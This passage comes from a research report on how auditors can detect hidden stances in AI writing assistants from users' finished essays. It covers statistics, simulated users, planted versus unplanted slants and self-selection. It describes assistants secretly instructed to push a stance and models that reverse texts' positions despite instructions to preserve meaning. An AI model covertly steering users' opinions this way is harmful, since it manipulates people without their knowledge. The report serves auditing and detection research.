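| 4 | 112 | 448 |
| 6 | 56 | 336 |
| 8 | 43 | 344 |
| 12 | 34 | 408 |

Adding a fourth task reduces the number of users needed by about 500 per group. After six or eight tasks, most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the users, and each further task reduces the number needed by less.

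These figures assume that the analyst knows t. In practice the analyst has to estimate t from the same few tasks and use a higher threshold to allow for that. Even with unlimited users, the probability of detection would then be only about 37% with three tasks, 79% with five and 90% with six.

Published experiments provide only rough evidence about t. In *When Stereotypes GTG*, the difference in a character's gender between the two kinds of suggestions ranged from 17 to 33 percentage points across five characters. The standard deviation of this difference was about a quarter of its average, much less than the 60% assumed in the table, and some of that variation must be sampling error. But all five tasks were short stories that involved a similar choice. Hossain and colleagues used four biographies, and the biased assistant clearly reduced independent language about women for three of them.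 An analyst who had only the fourth might have found nothing. However, each group wrote only about five essays on each version of a biography, so the exception may be due to chance.

The number of tasks needed to find a weak stance depends on whether t shrinks along with the average effect. If both shrink in proportion, the minimum stays at three tasks. If t comes from incidental differences between the assistants and stays at 0.3 while the average effect falls to 0.2, the minimum rises to 18. Planting the stance at several strengths, and testing several tasks at each, would show which case is closer to the truth.

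### Dividing the work between people and tasks

With 240 essays per group and the same assumptions as in the table, the probability of detection is 36% if 240 people each write one essay on the same task, 71% if 60 people each do the same four tasks, and 62% if 20 people each do the same twelve. Judd and colleagues advise adding to whichever sample is smaller when users and tasks vary about equally. In an experiment with 300 users and ten tasks, for example, adding ten tasks helps far more than adding ten users. Researchers often add to the larger sample instead. Judd and colleagues cite a review of one field in which the average study had 80 participants but only 12 items for them to respond to.

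Few people will write twelve essays, so the experimenter can instead divide the users into blocks and give each block its own tasks. Dividing 60 people per group into five blocks of 12, with each person still writing four essays, raises the number of tasks to 20 and the probability of detection from 71% to 92%. Both assistants must appear in every block so that a difference between tasks isn't mistaken for a difference between assistants.

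Work collected from ordinary users already covers many tasks, which helps support general claims. But differences between tasks affect the scores (a complaint to the council is more negative than a wedding speech), and the users of two assistants may use them for different kinds of work. An experimenter who sets the tasks can keep these differences out of the comparison.

The study would also need fewer users if each person used both assistants, because the person's own leanings would cancel out. Judd and colleagues warn that in such designs the first condition can affect the second, and participants may guess what the study is about. Both are concerns here, because an assistant can change the opinions its users bring to their next essay.

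All of these sample sizes are for a single trial. A detection curve requires many trials at each strength, because a trial either finds the stance or doesn't. Estimating a detection rate near 80% to within 10 percentage points takes about 60 trials. With 63 users per group, two groups per trial and five strengths, the full curve would require about 38,000 people. The zero dose needs just as many trials, and even if none of 60 produced a false alarm, the true false-alarm rate could still be up to about 5%.

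Drawing many small samples from one large pool of essays would be much cheaper. An experimenter with 1,000 essays from each group could repeatedly draw 63 from each and count how often the analysis finds the stance. But every trial would use the same assistants, planted stance and tasks, so the experimenter could not learn how often the method would work with a different stance.

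## Simulated users in place of people

A full detection curve could take about 38,000 people, more than most research budgets allow. Simulated users, which are language models instructed to act like people working with the assistant, might be a cheap substitute. They could supply thousands of sessions for every strength in a dose series. But the resulting curve would apply to people only if simulated users take up about as much of the planted stance as people do and their work varies about as much.

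### Setting up a simulated user

In *GenAI as an 'Invisible Hand' in Opinion Dynamics*, Grisold and Schneider (2026) simulated 50,000 group discussions of controversial statements. Each simulated person had a profile with details such as religion, education and political leaning, and began by rating a statement on a five-point scale and giving a short reason. The person then read a reply from another simulated person and one from an assistant instructed to agree, disagree or stay neutral. Both replies went into a memory of the last four interactions, and the person rated the statement again. Each discussion ran for seven rounds in all.

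In socially mixed groups, an assistant that disagreed and knew the person's profile changed the average rating by 0.21 points, compared with 0.12 without the profile. The researchers offer these results as hypotheses and did not compare them with people's behaviour. The size of the effect depends partly on the design, because each round adds one reply from a person and one from the assistant, so half of the replies in memory always come from the assistant. Someone who discussed a car ban once with an assistant and all month with neighbours would mostly remember what the neighbours said.

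Simulating written work also requires a rule for accepting or editing suggestions. *MindCopilot* (Fang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) uses a staged rule. It first checks whether a suggestion is grammatical and continues the text correctly, then whether it fits the writer's style and intended meaning, and it rejects any suggestion that fails a stage. The full rule matched experts' decisions in 69% to 82% of cases, depending on the model that applied it. But Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance on a scale where 1 is perfect, was only 0.15 to 0.25.

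The rule for accepting suggestions can determine uptake before the simulation starts. Suppose that simulated supporters of the car ban write only sentences in favour of it and reject any suggestion that contradicts their view. Their essays will favour the ban whichever assistant they use, so uptake is zero. If they instead accept any grammatical suggestion, and every sentence starts as a suggestion, uptake is close to 100%.

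Models that decide for themselves whether a simulated user is persuaded often decide differently from real people. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026) used replies from a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and say which replies changed their mind. Half of the selected replies had changed the poster's mind. Eight models played the original posters, and their agreement with the posters' real decisions was slight (kappa of 0.08 to 0.18). The published error rates imply that Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite changed its mind after about 80% of the replies and GLM-4.7 after about 33%. When asked to predict the poster's reaction instead of playing the poster, all eight models reported fewer changes of mind.

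Using several simulators is only a limited safeguard, because the models agreed with one another considerably more than with people.

### Simulated and human editing

In *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task*, Gröner and Chiou (2026) studied a problem close to the reverse of indirect detection. A program summarized short articles, a user edited each summary to suit an audience, and the program tried to infer the user's preferences from the edits. The better its inferences, the less the user should have to change in later summaries.

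In the simulation, GPT-4o played users writing for one of four audiences, such as children watching television or busy managers. For each of 20 articles, GPT-4o first decided whether the summary was suitable and edited it only if it was not. Without this first step, it rewrote summaries that needed no changes. After seeing just one edited summary, the program's two methods of inferring preferences both beat a version that inferred nothing, but they then stopped improving.

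With people, one method brought no significant improvement over ten summaries. The other did, but only eight people used it, and they all seemed to have just cut sentences. Gröner and Chiou conclude that neither method was worth its extra computation, the opposite of what the simulation suggested. They explain that GPT-4o's edits were more extreme and more consistent than people's, which made its preferences easier to infer. For example, its edited summaries for children averaged 157 tokens, compared with 88 for people's.

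Consistent behaviour would also make an assistant's stance easier to detect, because less random variation would hide it. But GPT-4o's heavy rewriting could remove more of the assistant's wording than people would, so the experiment doesn't show whether simulated users or people would pass on more of a stance.

The human sample was also unusual. Of 76 recruits, 64 finished. The researchers excluded 18 of them for finishing in under five minutes and 16 for leaving the first summary unchanged, and kept the other 30. These exclusions make sense in a study of editing, but in a test of indirect detection, removing people who accept the assistant's text unchanged would make uptake look too low, because they pass on the most of its stance.

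### A simulated twin for each participant

In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 530 people from 52 countries talk to four versions of a Llama model without knowing which was which, then rank them. GPT-4o played a twin of each participant, based on the person's demographic details and their own descriptions of their values and how an AI should behave. In one condition the twin ranked the participant's conversations, and in the other it held its own conversations before ranking.

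The twins closely reproduced the overall popularity of the four models (correlations of 0.99 and 0.98 with people's rankings), though a high correlation is not very hard to get with only four models. They were much worse at predicting individuals' preferences. Twins that held their own conversations picked the person's favourite model 32% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Twins that read the person's conversations did so 40% of the time. People's own ratings and rankings agreed on a favourite 69% of the time.

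Poor individual predictions would matter little if the averages were right, since indirect detection compares groups. But these averages describe which model people liked, and the twins behaved differently from people in ways that could affect what they wrote:

- Twins flattered the assistant and agreed with it more, scoring 3.41 on a ten-point scale against 1.18 for people. They might therefore accept more of its suggestions.
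- They differed much less from one another in what they talked about, and rarely raised sensitive subjects such as abortion or immigration. A stance on those subjects would have little chance to appear.
- When they held their own conversations, they ranked the first model listed as the best 45% of the time and the last one 7% of the time. If an assistant offers several suggestions at once, their order could affect uptake more than their content.

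The assistants' replies to twins were also 1.25 points more opinionated on a ten-point scale than their replies to people. A planted stance might therefore appear more strongly in replies to simulated users, even before any user has accepted any of it, so the experimenter would need to run the manipulation check with both kinds of user. Kirk and colleagues note that they tested a common but fairly simple method with GPT-4o, and that more advanced simulators may do better.

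### Pushback against the assistant

Huang (2026), in *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?*, tested how well newer models simulate user pushback, which bears directly on uptake. The study uses real conversations from WildChat, a public collection, in which the assistant clearly challenged or endorsed a position the user had stated. A simulator received each conversation through that reply and wrote the user's next message. Another language model then judged whether the real and simulated users pushed back, either by disputing the assistant's reply or by insisting on their own position.

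Real users who replied pushed back after 20.5% of challenges and 8.2% of endorsements. The main simulator, GPT-6 Luna, pushed back after 27.1% of each. Another analysis, not planned in advance, divided the conversations by whether a language model judged the assistant's position correct.

| Assistant's reply | Assistant's position | Real users who pushed back | GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Challenges the user | Correct | 19.3% | 21.1% |
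| Challenges the user | Incorrect | 23.8% | 48.8% |
| Endorses the user's view | Correct | 7.2% | 16.2% |
| Endorses the user's view | Incorrect | 12.2% | 58.1% |

Real users reacted mainly to whether the assistant agreed with them, while simulated users reacted mainly to whether it was right. For example, one user argued that nothing ever falls into a black hole, and the assistant agreed with part of the reasoning. The real user then repeated the argument, but the simulated user explained why the argument was wrong, even though it was supposed to hold that view.

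If an assistant defends the car ban with false statistics, simulated users like these would probably resist much more than people, so the simulation would understate uptake. If it uses accurate but one-sided arguments, overall resistance might be closer to people's, but simulated supporters of the ban would object too often. The simulation would then misrepresent how uptake depends on a user's prior opinion.

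As a simulated user, Claude Opus 5.5 pushed back more often after challenges (43.4%) than after endorsements (23.6%), but it objected at least twice as often as people did. Showing Luna examples of real users' replies brought its overall pushback rate closer to theirs but did not make it respond to disagreement. Luna did push back more after challenges than after endorsements when it was told to use only knowledge the user had shown and to react to whether the assistant agreed. These instructions worked mainly by stopping Luna from disputing its own position, and it still objected to about half of the incorrect challenges.

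The size of the gap between Luna and real users is uncertain. Luna often answered a challenge with "I meant ...", and an AI reader that examined messages of this kind judged about half of them to be insistence. Counting those as pushback would shrink the gap from 12 percentage points to between 5 and 8. Language models did all the labelling for the study, and one alternative judge found almost no gap in a smaller sample.

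### When simulated uptake is wrong

Simulations seem to exaggerate effects more often than they understate them. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) reviews two large comparisons in which simulated effects correlated with human ones but were larger on average. In one comparison, models also produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that were not significant in people. Several other studies found that simulated answers vary less than people's.

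Simulated people can also react less than real people do. In *What Does Matching a Human Intervention Effect Establish?*, Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026) reconstructed two experiments that told people how widely others support action on climate change. Real people's beliefs about what others think shifted by 0.351 standard deviations, while the beliefs of people simulated by Claude Sonnet 5.5 shifted by only 0.065.

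Either kind of error affects the planned sample size. Suppose the 60-point gap between the two car-ban assistants produces a 30-point gap in simulated users' essays but a 15-point gap in people's essays. If both sets of essay scores have a standard deviation of 30 points, the effect size is 1.0 in the simulation and 0.5 in people. Going by the simulation, the experimenter would recruit 16 people per group when 63 are needed, and would detect the stance about 29% of the time instead of the intended 80%.

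Low variation among the simulated essays makes this worse. If their standard deviation is only 20 points, the simulated effect size is 1.5 and seven people per group seem to be enough. With seven real people per group, the sensitivity would be about 15%. If the simulation instead understates uptake, the experimenter may recruit too many people or abandon a method that works.

A simulator whose responses resemble people's may still get an experiment's effects wrong. *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (Li, 2026) compared simulated responses with those of 59,508 people in 62 countries. How closely the responses resembled people's was only weakly related to how accurately they reproduced an experiment's effects, and choosing models or prompts for realism could make the estimates less accurate.

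### Correcting the simulation with a small human study

A small human study can show how far off the simulation is. In an invented example, the experimenter runs 5,000 simulated users with each car-ban assistant and finds a 30-point gap between the two sets of essays. The experimenter then recruits 100 people per assistant and gives each person a simulated twin with the same profile, initial opinion and task. The gap between the assistants is 14 points in the people's essays and 32 in the twins'.

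Hullman and colleagues describe how prediction-powered inference, the method used earlier to correct machine labels, can also correct a simulation:

corrected gap = people's gap − weight × (twins' gap − gap among all simulated users)

The weight depends on how well the twins predict individual people. If the twins' essay scores correlate at 0.3 with people's, and the standard deviations are 20 points for the twins and 30 for people, the best weight is 0.3 × 30/20 = 0.45. The corrected gap is then 14 − 0.45 × (32 − 30) = 13.1 points.

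The correction removes the exaggeration, but adding 10,000 simulated users only narrows the 95% margin of error from ±8.3 points, for the human study alone, to ±7.9. Gains in precision have been similarly small in real studies. In one study that Hullman and colleagues cite, adding 100,000 simulated decisions to 10,000 human ones was equivalent to adding at most 1,275 human decisions.

For a dose series, the experimenter also needs estimates at stance strengths that haven't been tested with people. The simplest approach is to assume that people show the same fraction of the simulated effect at every strength, here 13.1/30, or about 44%. If a weaker stance produces a 10-point gap in the simulation, people's essays should differ by about 4.4 points. Detecting that difference takes about 730 people per group, compared with 63 if calculated from the simulation alone. Because the fraction comes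 from a small study, the number needed per group could be anywhere from about 290 to 4,700.

Shao and colleagues' reanalysis of GPT-4's predictions for 70 survey experiments gives some support for rescaling. The original predictions had 10% less squared error than always predicting no effect. Multiplying them by a factor estimated from the other experiments increased that reduction to 66%. But that factor came from dozens of experiments, and one human study at one strength can't show whether the fraction stays the same as the stance gets weaker.

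The fraction is hard to check at weak doses because the human effects there are small. Shao and colleagues calculate that confirming a match to within 0.2 standard deviations takes at least about 136 people per group, however many simulated users there are. Even a match that close may mean little, because if people's essays differ by only 0.05 standard deviations, a simulation in which nobody responds to the assistant is also within 0.2 of the human effect.

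### Finding faults before recruiting people

Simulated users are more useful for testing the analysis. An experimenter can make them copy every suggestion into their essays and check whether the analyst finds the stance. If the analyst doesn't find it, the fault lies in the suggestions, the scoring or the statistics, and recruiting people would not help. The experimenter can also use simulated users to cheaply run false-alarm trials, in which both groups use the same neutral assistant.

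A simulation can also improve the design of the human study. Gröner and Chiou saw that their simulated results levelled off early, so they asked people to edit ten summaries instead of 20, and they cut the number of audiences from four to two. Hullman and colleagues suggest using simulations to find tasks that participants might misunderstand and to choose between designs, but they warn that simulations may rank designs only coarsely. In four simulated experiments, the models predicted the direction of ten of 12 effects correctly, and both mistakes involved smaller effects.

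Because the acceptance rule can determine uptake, an experimenter can also set uptake to chosen levels, such as 10%, 25% and 50%, and draw a detection curve for each. The human study then only has to estimate which level is realistic for the task, though human users may still vary more than simulated ones.

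## Whether success with planted stances carries over to unplanted values

A detection curve measured with planted stances describes only planted stances, even if the data come from thousands of real people. An auditor usually wants to know about values an assistant picked up in ordinary training, and nobody has a known list of those to check the results against.

The main reason to expect success to carry over is that the analyst sees only the users' work, and users respond to the assistant's suggestions, whatever caused them. If a planted assistant and a deployed one made the same suggestions to similar people doing the same tasks, the two sets of essays would differ only by chance, and the analysis would work equally well on both. *Reactive Writers* describes people who co-write with an opinionated assistant as shifting from recalling their own ideas to evaluating and elaborating on the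 assistant's. This shift could happen whether or not the assistant's stance was planted. Properties that nobody planted can also show up in finished work. *When Stereotypes GTG* cites a study by Padmakumar and He in which the similarity of essays to one another depended on how varied the assistant's suggestions were.

An assistant with a planted stance may make different suggestions from one whose values come from ordinary training. Planted stances are usually strong, limited to a single question, openly one-sided and constant throughout the task. Values from ordinary training may be weak, mixed with other values, implied instead of stated, and dependent on what the user has written. A method that detects planted stances could therefore miss these values, even though the origin of a slant makes no difference in itself.

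### How strong and steady unplanted slants are

Some planted stances have very large effects. In *Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction*, participants chose traits for male and female characters, first without help and then with character descriptions from GPT-3.5 that reinforced gender stereotypes, challenged them or were neutral. The difference between these conditions accounted for about 60% of the variation in scores that other factors did not explain (partial η² = 0.60). A method that detects an effect this large could easily miss one a tenth of the size.

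Unplanted slants can also be strong, but their strength varies a lot between topics. The table shows how often Qwen3-32B, one of the models Tsirtsis and colleagues tested, reversed the stance of human texts when rewriting them, despite instructions to preserve their meaning. The rows on the death penalty and cloning come from arguments, and the rest come from posts.

| Topic | Texts in favour that became "against" | Texts against that became "in favour" |
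|---|---|---|
| Feminism | 1.1% | 35.7% |
| Acknowledging climate change | 3.3% | 28.6% |
| Death penalty | 15.4% | 1.0% |
| Atheism | 7.8% | 2.4% |
| Hillary Clinton | 1.1% | 6.8% |
| Donald Trump | 3.7% | 7.7% |
| Cloning | 4.1% | 4.0% |

The first three rows would fit an assistant with liberal values, but the row on atheism doesn't fit well. Posts about both Clinton and Trump changed to support more often than to opposition, which looks more like a preference for positive statements than a political leaning. A test with one strong stance on one topic would not show how well an analyst could describe this mixture. The table also probably overstates how many of these changes would reach finished work, since many writers would reject a post that reversed their opinion.

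An unplanted slant can also disappear as soon as the user provides some context. In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha, 2024), 60 people in India and 58 in the United States wrote four short texts in English, one each about a favourite food, celebrity and festival, and an email asking their boss for two weeks' leave. A randomly chosen part of each group received suggestions of up to ten words from GPT-4o, with no planted stance.

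The assistant's first suggestion for a festival was always Christmas. This is as one-sided as any planted stance, yet it had almost no visible effect on the Indian participants' choices. Five of the 36 with suggestions wrote about Christmas (13.9%), compared with three of the 24 without (12.5%). In one essay the writer typed "Di" and the assistant completed the word as "Diwali". The assistant's first food suggestion was always pizza or sushi. Three assisted Indian participants chose sushi and no unassisted one did, but chance alone would put all three in the assisted group about one time in five.

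Jakesch and colleagues repeated a hidden instruction to keep their assistant from giving way to the user like this. A test with such a steady stance will overstate how often the same analysis would detect a slant that changes with context.

Agarwal and colleagues also tried planting a Western slant by adding "Give American suggestions" to the model's instructions. The model behaved in much the same way with and without this instruction, making Western suggestions by default and Indian ones once the text provided an Indian context. The researchers left the instruction out because real users may not give one like it. This informal comparison is a small piece of evidence that success with planted stances carries over to unplanted values, since the instructed slant and the trained one looked alike.

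### Western style in Indian writers' essays

The suggestions had a clearer effect on how the Indian participants wrote than on which subjects they chose. For example, an unassisted essay about Diwali described worshipping the goddess Laxmi, while an assisted one focused on lights, sweets, gifts and family gatherings. Neither essay argues for anything, so counting sentences for and against a position would not distinguish them.

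Agarwal and colleagues instead turned each essay into an embedding and compared the embeddings. The average similarity between Indian and American essays on the same subject was 0.48 without suggestions and 0.54 with them, where 1 means the same. The suggestions also made it harder for a classifier to tell which country a writer came from. Its accuracy fell from 90.6% to 83.5% across all tasks, and from 82.9% to 60% on the emails alone, where always guessing the larger group would have been right about 55% of the time.

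Indian and American essays becoming more alike does not by itself show that the assistant has Western values. Any shared assistant might make essays more alike, and essays within each country also became more similar. The researchers therefore compared assisted essays from each country with unassisted essays from the other. Suggestions moved Indian writing towards unassisted American writing (d = 0.22) more than they moved American writing towards unassisted Indian writing (d = 0.12).

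Part of this difference may arise because Indian participants relied more on the assistant, which supplied 53% of the text in their essays and 42% in American ones. If the shift is proportional to the amount of assisted text, equal reliance would raise the American figure from 0.12 to about 0.15 and remove about 30% of the difference. The researchers argue that heavier reliance is part of the cultural harm and shouldn't be controlled for. That is reasonable in a study of harm, but an analyst who wants to infer the assistant's values has to separate their effect from that of heavier reliance. The statistical tests also make the results look more certain than they are, because they treat thousands of essay pairs as independent. The 2,784 unassisted pairs, for instance, come from only 53 writers.

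A third group whose assistant defaulted to Indian foods, festivals and ways of writing would have helped a lot. If its Indian users had also moved towards American style, the likely cause would be something assistants have in common, such as generic phrasing. If they had moved the other way, the case for a Western slant in GPT-4o would be much stronger. This group would also have shown whether 24 to 36 writers are enough to detect a known cultural slant in people's choices. Without it, the nearly unchanged number of essays about Christmas could mean that the slant had no effect or that the experiment was too small to detect one.

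### Slants that assistants share

Röttger and colleagues compared each writer's own paragraph with an AI-assisted paragraph by the same writer to control for differences between people. AI assistance made writers seem more extreme to readers, and instructing the model to preserve the writer's position did not significantly reduce this effect (7.4 points without the instruction and 6.2 with it, p = .08). Warning writers that AI assistance could change how readers saw them did not lead them to edit more. An unplanted tendency can therefore be harder to counteract than a planted stance that fades when the user objects.

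The size of the change still depended on what the user supplied. Across 20 ratings on a 100-point scale, the average change was 10.5 points when the model had only a number showing how much the writer agreed with a proposition, and 4.8 points when it rewrote the writer's full paragraph. Here too, sensitivity measured on drafts the model writes in full would overstate the sensitivity for lighter editing.

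Claude, DeepSeek and ChatGPT changed the ratings by almost the same average amount (8.8, 8.7 and 8.6 points), mostly in the same directions. Such similarity makes it hard to detect deployed assistants' values by comparing them with each other. Experimenters can plant opposite stances, but two companies' assistants may well lean the same way. If one assistant moves essays half a standard deviation towards a car ban and another moves them 0.4 in the same direction, the difference is only 0.1. Detecting it takes about 1,570 users per group, compared with 16 if the assistants move essays half a standard deviation in opposite directions. Finding no difference would show that the assistants are similar, but not that either is neutral.

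Comparing assisted with unassisted writing would reveal a shared slant, but would not separate it from other effects of using an assistant, such as the confident prose that may have made the writers in this study seem more extreme. Adding assistants instructed to be left-wing, right-wing or moderate would have shown how each stance changes the ratings, and whether any of those changes resembles the pattern from the unmodified models.

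One of the follow-up studies came close to such a control. Röttger and colleagues trained two models to predict how readers would judge a writer's position, then used them to choose the draft that best matched the writer's own. This cut the increase in perceived extremity from 7.4 points to 3.4, so a deliberate change in the assistant did show up in the ratings. But the increases in perceived confidence and clarity also fell by about 27% each, although the selection did not target them. The increase in extremity fell by about twice that percentage, so an analyst who didn't know the target might still have guessed it. With a weaker intervention, the three reductions would be harder to tell apart.

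### Making planted stances more realistic

An experimenter could remove several of the differences between planted and unplanted slants. Planting weak stances addresses the difference in strength. Planting several at once, on different topics and not all on the same political side, makes the task more like describing the mixture of slants in Qwen. The experimenter can also instruct the assistant to express a stance only through its choice of examples and emphasis, and to drop it once the user indicates a view.

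A good way to choose the strengths would be to measure a deployed assistant's slant on each topic, as Tsirtsis and colleagues did, and plant slants of the same sizes with the directions shuffled. The analyst then couldn't get the right answer by assuming the assistant leans the way most assistants do. The experimenter would still have to check the suggestions users received, since a complicated set of instructions can fail in more ways. Fine-tuning the stances into the model instead could let the analyst identify the planted assistant by side effects such as a more validating tone.

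However good the planting method, an experimenter can plant only a stance that somebody has thought of and can describe, while an unplanted value may have no convenient name. A partial solution is to use unmodified assistants that are already known to differ. The experimenter would have to measure the difference in the assistants' suggestions, not in their stated opinions, then randomly assign users to the assistants and give an analyst only the finished work. The experimenter would then know the correct answer without having planted it. The study by Agarwal and colleagues had both logged suggestions and finished essays, but only one assistant.

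### When users choose their assistant

Most of the experiments that involved users assigned them assistants at random. In ordinary life, people or their employers choose the assistant, so users of different assistants can differ before they start using them.

Suppose two assistants have no stance on the car ban, but one is popular with young people in city centres and the other with suburban business owners. If the first group favours the ban in 57.5% of its sentences and the second in 42.5%, the difference is 15 points, the same gap that two strongly opposed assistants produced in the earlier example. Adjusting for users' age, location or occupation helps if the analyst has this information and it captures the differences that matter, but outsiders can rarely be sure that it does.

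People also choose when to use an assistant. In one simulation, Tsirtsis and colleagues assume that people use AI less as their opinions move away from the middle. For instance, someone with no leaning might use it for 60% of their posts and someone at either extreme for only 10%. Assisted posts would then be more moderate than unassisted ones even if the assistant changed nothing. An analyst could mistake this for the effect of an assistant that tends to write essays that take no side. This pattern of use is plausible, though the simulation doesn't show that it occurs, and an experiment that assigns assistants to people would hide it.

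A further complication is that users of deployed assistants read one another's work. Tsirtsis and colleagues model a network in which every post passes through the same assistant. In a simple version, where everyone is equally stubborn and influence is evenly balanced, the long-run change in average opinion is

long-run change = one-off change × (1 − s) / (1 − m × (1 − s))

Here s is the weight people give to their original opinion, and m is the share of a difference in opinion between two users that remains after the assistant edits their posts. With s = 0.3 and m = 0.9, a one-off change of 5 points grows to about 9.5. If users of a neutral assistant also read these posts, their opinions would move, and the difference between the two groups could shrink while the assistant's total influence grew.

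### Validating the comparison that will be used

A validation should copy the comparison the auditor will make. An auditor who can recruit people and randomly assign them deployed assistants can rely on planted experiments with random assignment, provided the planted stances are realistic. Random assignment is the simplest way to avoid self-selection, but it means the auditor can't use the large amount of work people have already produced.

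If the auditor has to compare people who chose their own assistants, participants in the validation should choose theirs too. An experimenter could offer two writing tools with different names and designs and let people pick one. Some trials would plant a stance in one of the tools, and others would plant none. Any stance the analyst reports when neither tool has one is a false alarm, and the false-alarm rate would show how much self-selection distorts the results. Participants should agree beforehand to use a tool with undisclosed features, and the experimenter should tell them about any planted stance afterwards.

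Comparing the same users before and after their assistant's model changes removes stable differences between people. Suppose the share of sentences in favour of the ban rises from 60% to 70% among users whose assistant changed, and from 45% to 49% among users of another assistant that did not. The second group's 4-point rise might reflect the news, which leaves 6 points that the new model could explain. The experimenter can test this method by planting a stance on a known date and checking whether the analysis finds it, then repeating the analysis around dates when nothing changed.

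*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* includes an experiment with a planted stance and a similar design. Dolan (2026) reports in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* that, in the second experiment, the researchers measured people's attitudes weeks before the writing task. People with the slanted assistant moved from their earlier position towards the assistant's, while the control group didn't move. This is encouraging, but the experiment compared attitudes rather than written work, and the participants hadn't chosen their assistant.

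A before-and-after comparison can also go wrong if users who dislike the new model leave. And it cannot detect a slant that the old and new models share.

### Results from older models

Several of the planted-stance experiments used models that are now old. Jakesch and colleagues used GPT-3, Fisher and colleagues used GPT-3.5, and *When Stereotypes GTG* used Llama 2. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* is the closest to a newer replication of the experiment about social media. It found that both people's writing and their attitudes shifted. According to Dolan, it used GPT-3.5 with 1,485 people and GPT-4 with another 1,097. It isn't fully independent, because four of its six authors also worked on the earlier study.

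The career-plan experiment by Hossain and colleagues used Llama 3.3, the newest of these planted models, and found high uptake. Tsirtsis and colleagues found largely similar slants in a 2026 model, GPT-5.6 Luna, though without human users. The basic effect is therefore not limited to GPT-3, but the older uptake figures may not apply to current assistants. Newer models probably follow a planting instruction more reliably, which would make planted stances stronger. They may also adapt better to each user, which could make unplanted slants harder to find.

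### What a positive or null result means

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 deployed assistants have a stance of the kind an auditor is looking for, a prior probability of 10%. The method has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95%. It flags 80 of the 100 assistants with a stance and 45 of the 900 without one, so the probability that a flagged assistant has a stance is

80 / (80 + 45) = 64%

The method reports nothing for the other 20 assistants with a stance and 855 without one. After a null result, the probability of a stance is

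20 / (20 + 855) = 2.3%

Both results are informative if sensitivity is 80%, but that figure may come from trials with strong planted stances. Sensitivity to weaker, unplanted stances could be only 20%, in which case the method would flag 20 assistants with a stance and the same 45 without one.

| Sensitivity | Probability of a stance after a positive result | Probability of a stance after a null result |
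|---|---|---|
| 80% | 64% | 2% |
| 20% | 31% | 9% |

With the lower sensitivity, a null result reduces the probability of a stance only from 10% to about 9%, so the auditor learns almost nothing. An auditor who relied on the planted trials would report a 2% chance, when the real figure is nearly four times as high. A positive result still triples the probability, but the assistant probably has no stance.

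Self-selection mainly makes positive results less reliable. If differences between users reduce the specificity from 95% to 70% and the sensitivity stays at 80%, the method flags 270 assistants without a stance, and a flagged assistant has only a 23% chance of having one. Repeating the study with the same kinds of users wouldn't help much, because the same differences would probably produce the same false alarm.

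An auditor can make a null result more useful by stating how strong a stance it rules out. If the method detects a 30-point slant in suggestions 80% of the time but a 10-point slant only 15% of the time, a null result is good evidence against a 30-point slant but leaves a 10-point slant almost as likely as it was before the audit.
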